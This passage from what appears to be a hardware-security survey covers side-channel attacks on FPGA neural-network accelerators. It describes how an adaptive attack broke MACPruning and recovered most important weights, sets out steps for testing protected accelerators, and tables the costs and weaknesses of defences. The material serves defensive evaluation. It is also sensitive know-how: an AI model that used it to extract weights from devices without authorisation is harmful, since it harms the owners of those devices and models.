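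The main weakness is that the table never changes, so an attacker can apply it to their own training images and retrain. A better rule would not fix this. At a budget of 90, three rounds of retraining improved all five attack networks. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the victim's networks apparently were not retrained, but if the victim retrains, the attacker can too. Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust defence would have to vary at random or with the input.

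Randomness alone isn't enough either. MACPruning (Ding and colleagues, 2025) randomly skips the less important pixels in the first layer. The attacker doesn't know which products a running sum contains, so the number of traces needed should grow exponentially. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) broke their own implementation of MACPruning on a microcontroller. The program took different paths for important, less important and skipped pixels, and each path left a distinct pattern in the trace. They used these patterns to isolate the important multiplications, then ran an ordinary correlation attack. They recovered 96% of the important weights among the first eight of each neuron.

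An FPGA circuit can be built without such paths, but Casalino and colleagues argue that the method would still be ineffective. The important pixels are never skipped, so an attacker can still tell them apart, and the defence gives the most protection to the least valuable weights.

A test of a protected accelerator can follow these steps:

1. **Switch the defence off and attack.** If this fails, the equipment or the attack is at fault. With its random numbers turned off, *MaskedNet* gave up its weights after 200 traces.
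2. **Switch it on and give the attacker the full design.** Only the random numbers and the protected secrets stay hidden.
3. **Retrain every classifier or generator on traces from the protected device.** An attack trained on the unprotected version may fail only because the signal looks unfamiliar.
4. **Test more than averages.** The usual t-test can miss a difference in spread, so the tester should repeat it on squared traces. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) evaluates another option on a shuffled network, the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions.
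5. **Repeat the test on a hot chip.** *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites a 2024 paper on power leakage that heat caused in masked networks.
6. **Measure accuracy, speed and energy on the full task.** Six images were too few to show what pixel substitution cost the victim.

### Using voltage sensors as monitors

An FPGA's owner can detect unusual inputs with the same kind of sensors that attackers hide on the chip. Meyers used routing delay sensors to detect images unlike the training data by checking whether power readings crossed a threshold. The detector itself used 60 lookup tables and added no delay, though the sensors and detector together accounted for almost a quarter of the system's power use.

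Results varied widely with the type of image. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal digits, the detector missed none of the random noise images, 31% of the clothing pictures and 67% of the digits with added lines and other distortions. For a CIFAR-10 network, it missed 78% of traffic signs, while several standard methods based on class scores missed about half. Meyers didn't test adversarial examples, which differ far less from normal images, so the detector hasn't been shown to defend against evasion.

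A similar detector looks for hardware faults. When 1% of the weight bits were flipped in a digit CNN running at 30 images a second, the detector needed about one second to find the fault reliably with no false alarms. It took too long to detect the same share of flipped bits in a traffic-sign network, but those flips lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Anyone who adds such sensors should keep the readings away from other software on the device, because an attacker could use them too.

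### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Attack it stops or slows | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user per FPGA | Sensors in a neighbour's circuit | Idle space on the chip | Strong, but doesn't cover sensors hidden in the owner's design |
| Encrypted memory | Copying weights off the bus | Encryption and decryption on every transfer | Strong for stored data, but addresses and power still leak |
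| Whole network on the chip | Structure recovery from memory addresses | Limits the size of the network | Strong, because there is no traffic to observe |
| Added noise | Power and electromagnetic attacks | Energy on every run | Weak alone, because more traces overcome it |
| Shuffling | Weight extraction | 0.56% time and 2.46% area on a small ARM system | Moderate, mostly from microcontrollers |
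| Channel-level parallelism | Weight extraction | Unclear | Moderate, from one layer of three networks with no adaptive attack |
| Leakage-aware training | Image recovery | Under 1% of accuracy | Limited to digits on one type of board |
| Masking with two shares | Weight extraction from average power | 2.7 times the lookup tables to 5.9 times the area | Strong for small binarised networks, but second-order attacks can succeed |
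| Random skipping of pixels | Weight extraction | Some accuracy | Broken by an adaptive attack |
| Fixed pixel substitution | Recognising an image's category | 11–44 points of accuracy at the smallest budget | Tested at scale and ineffective |
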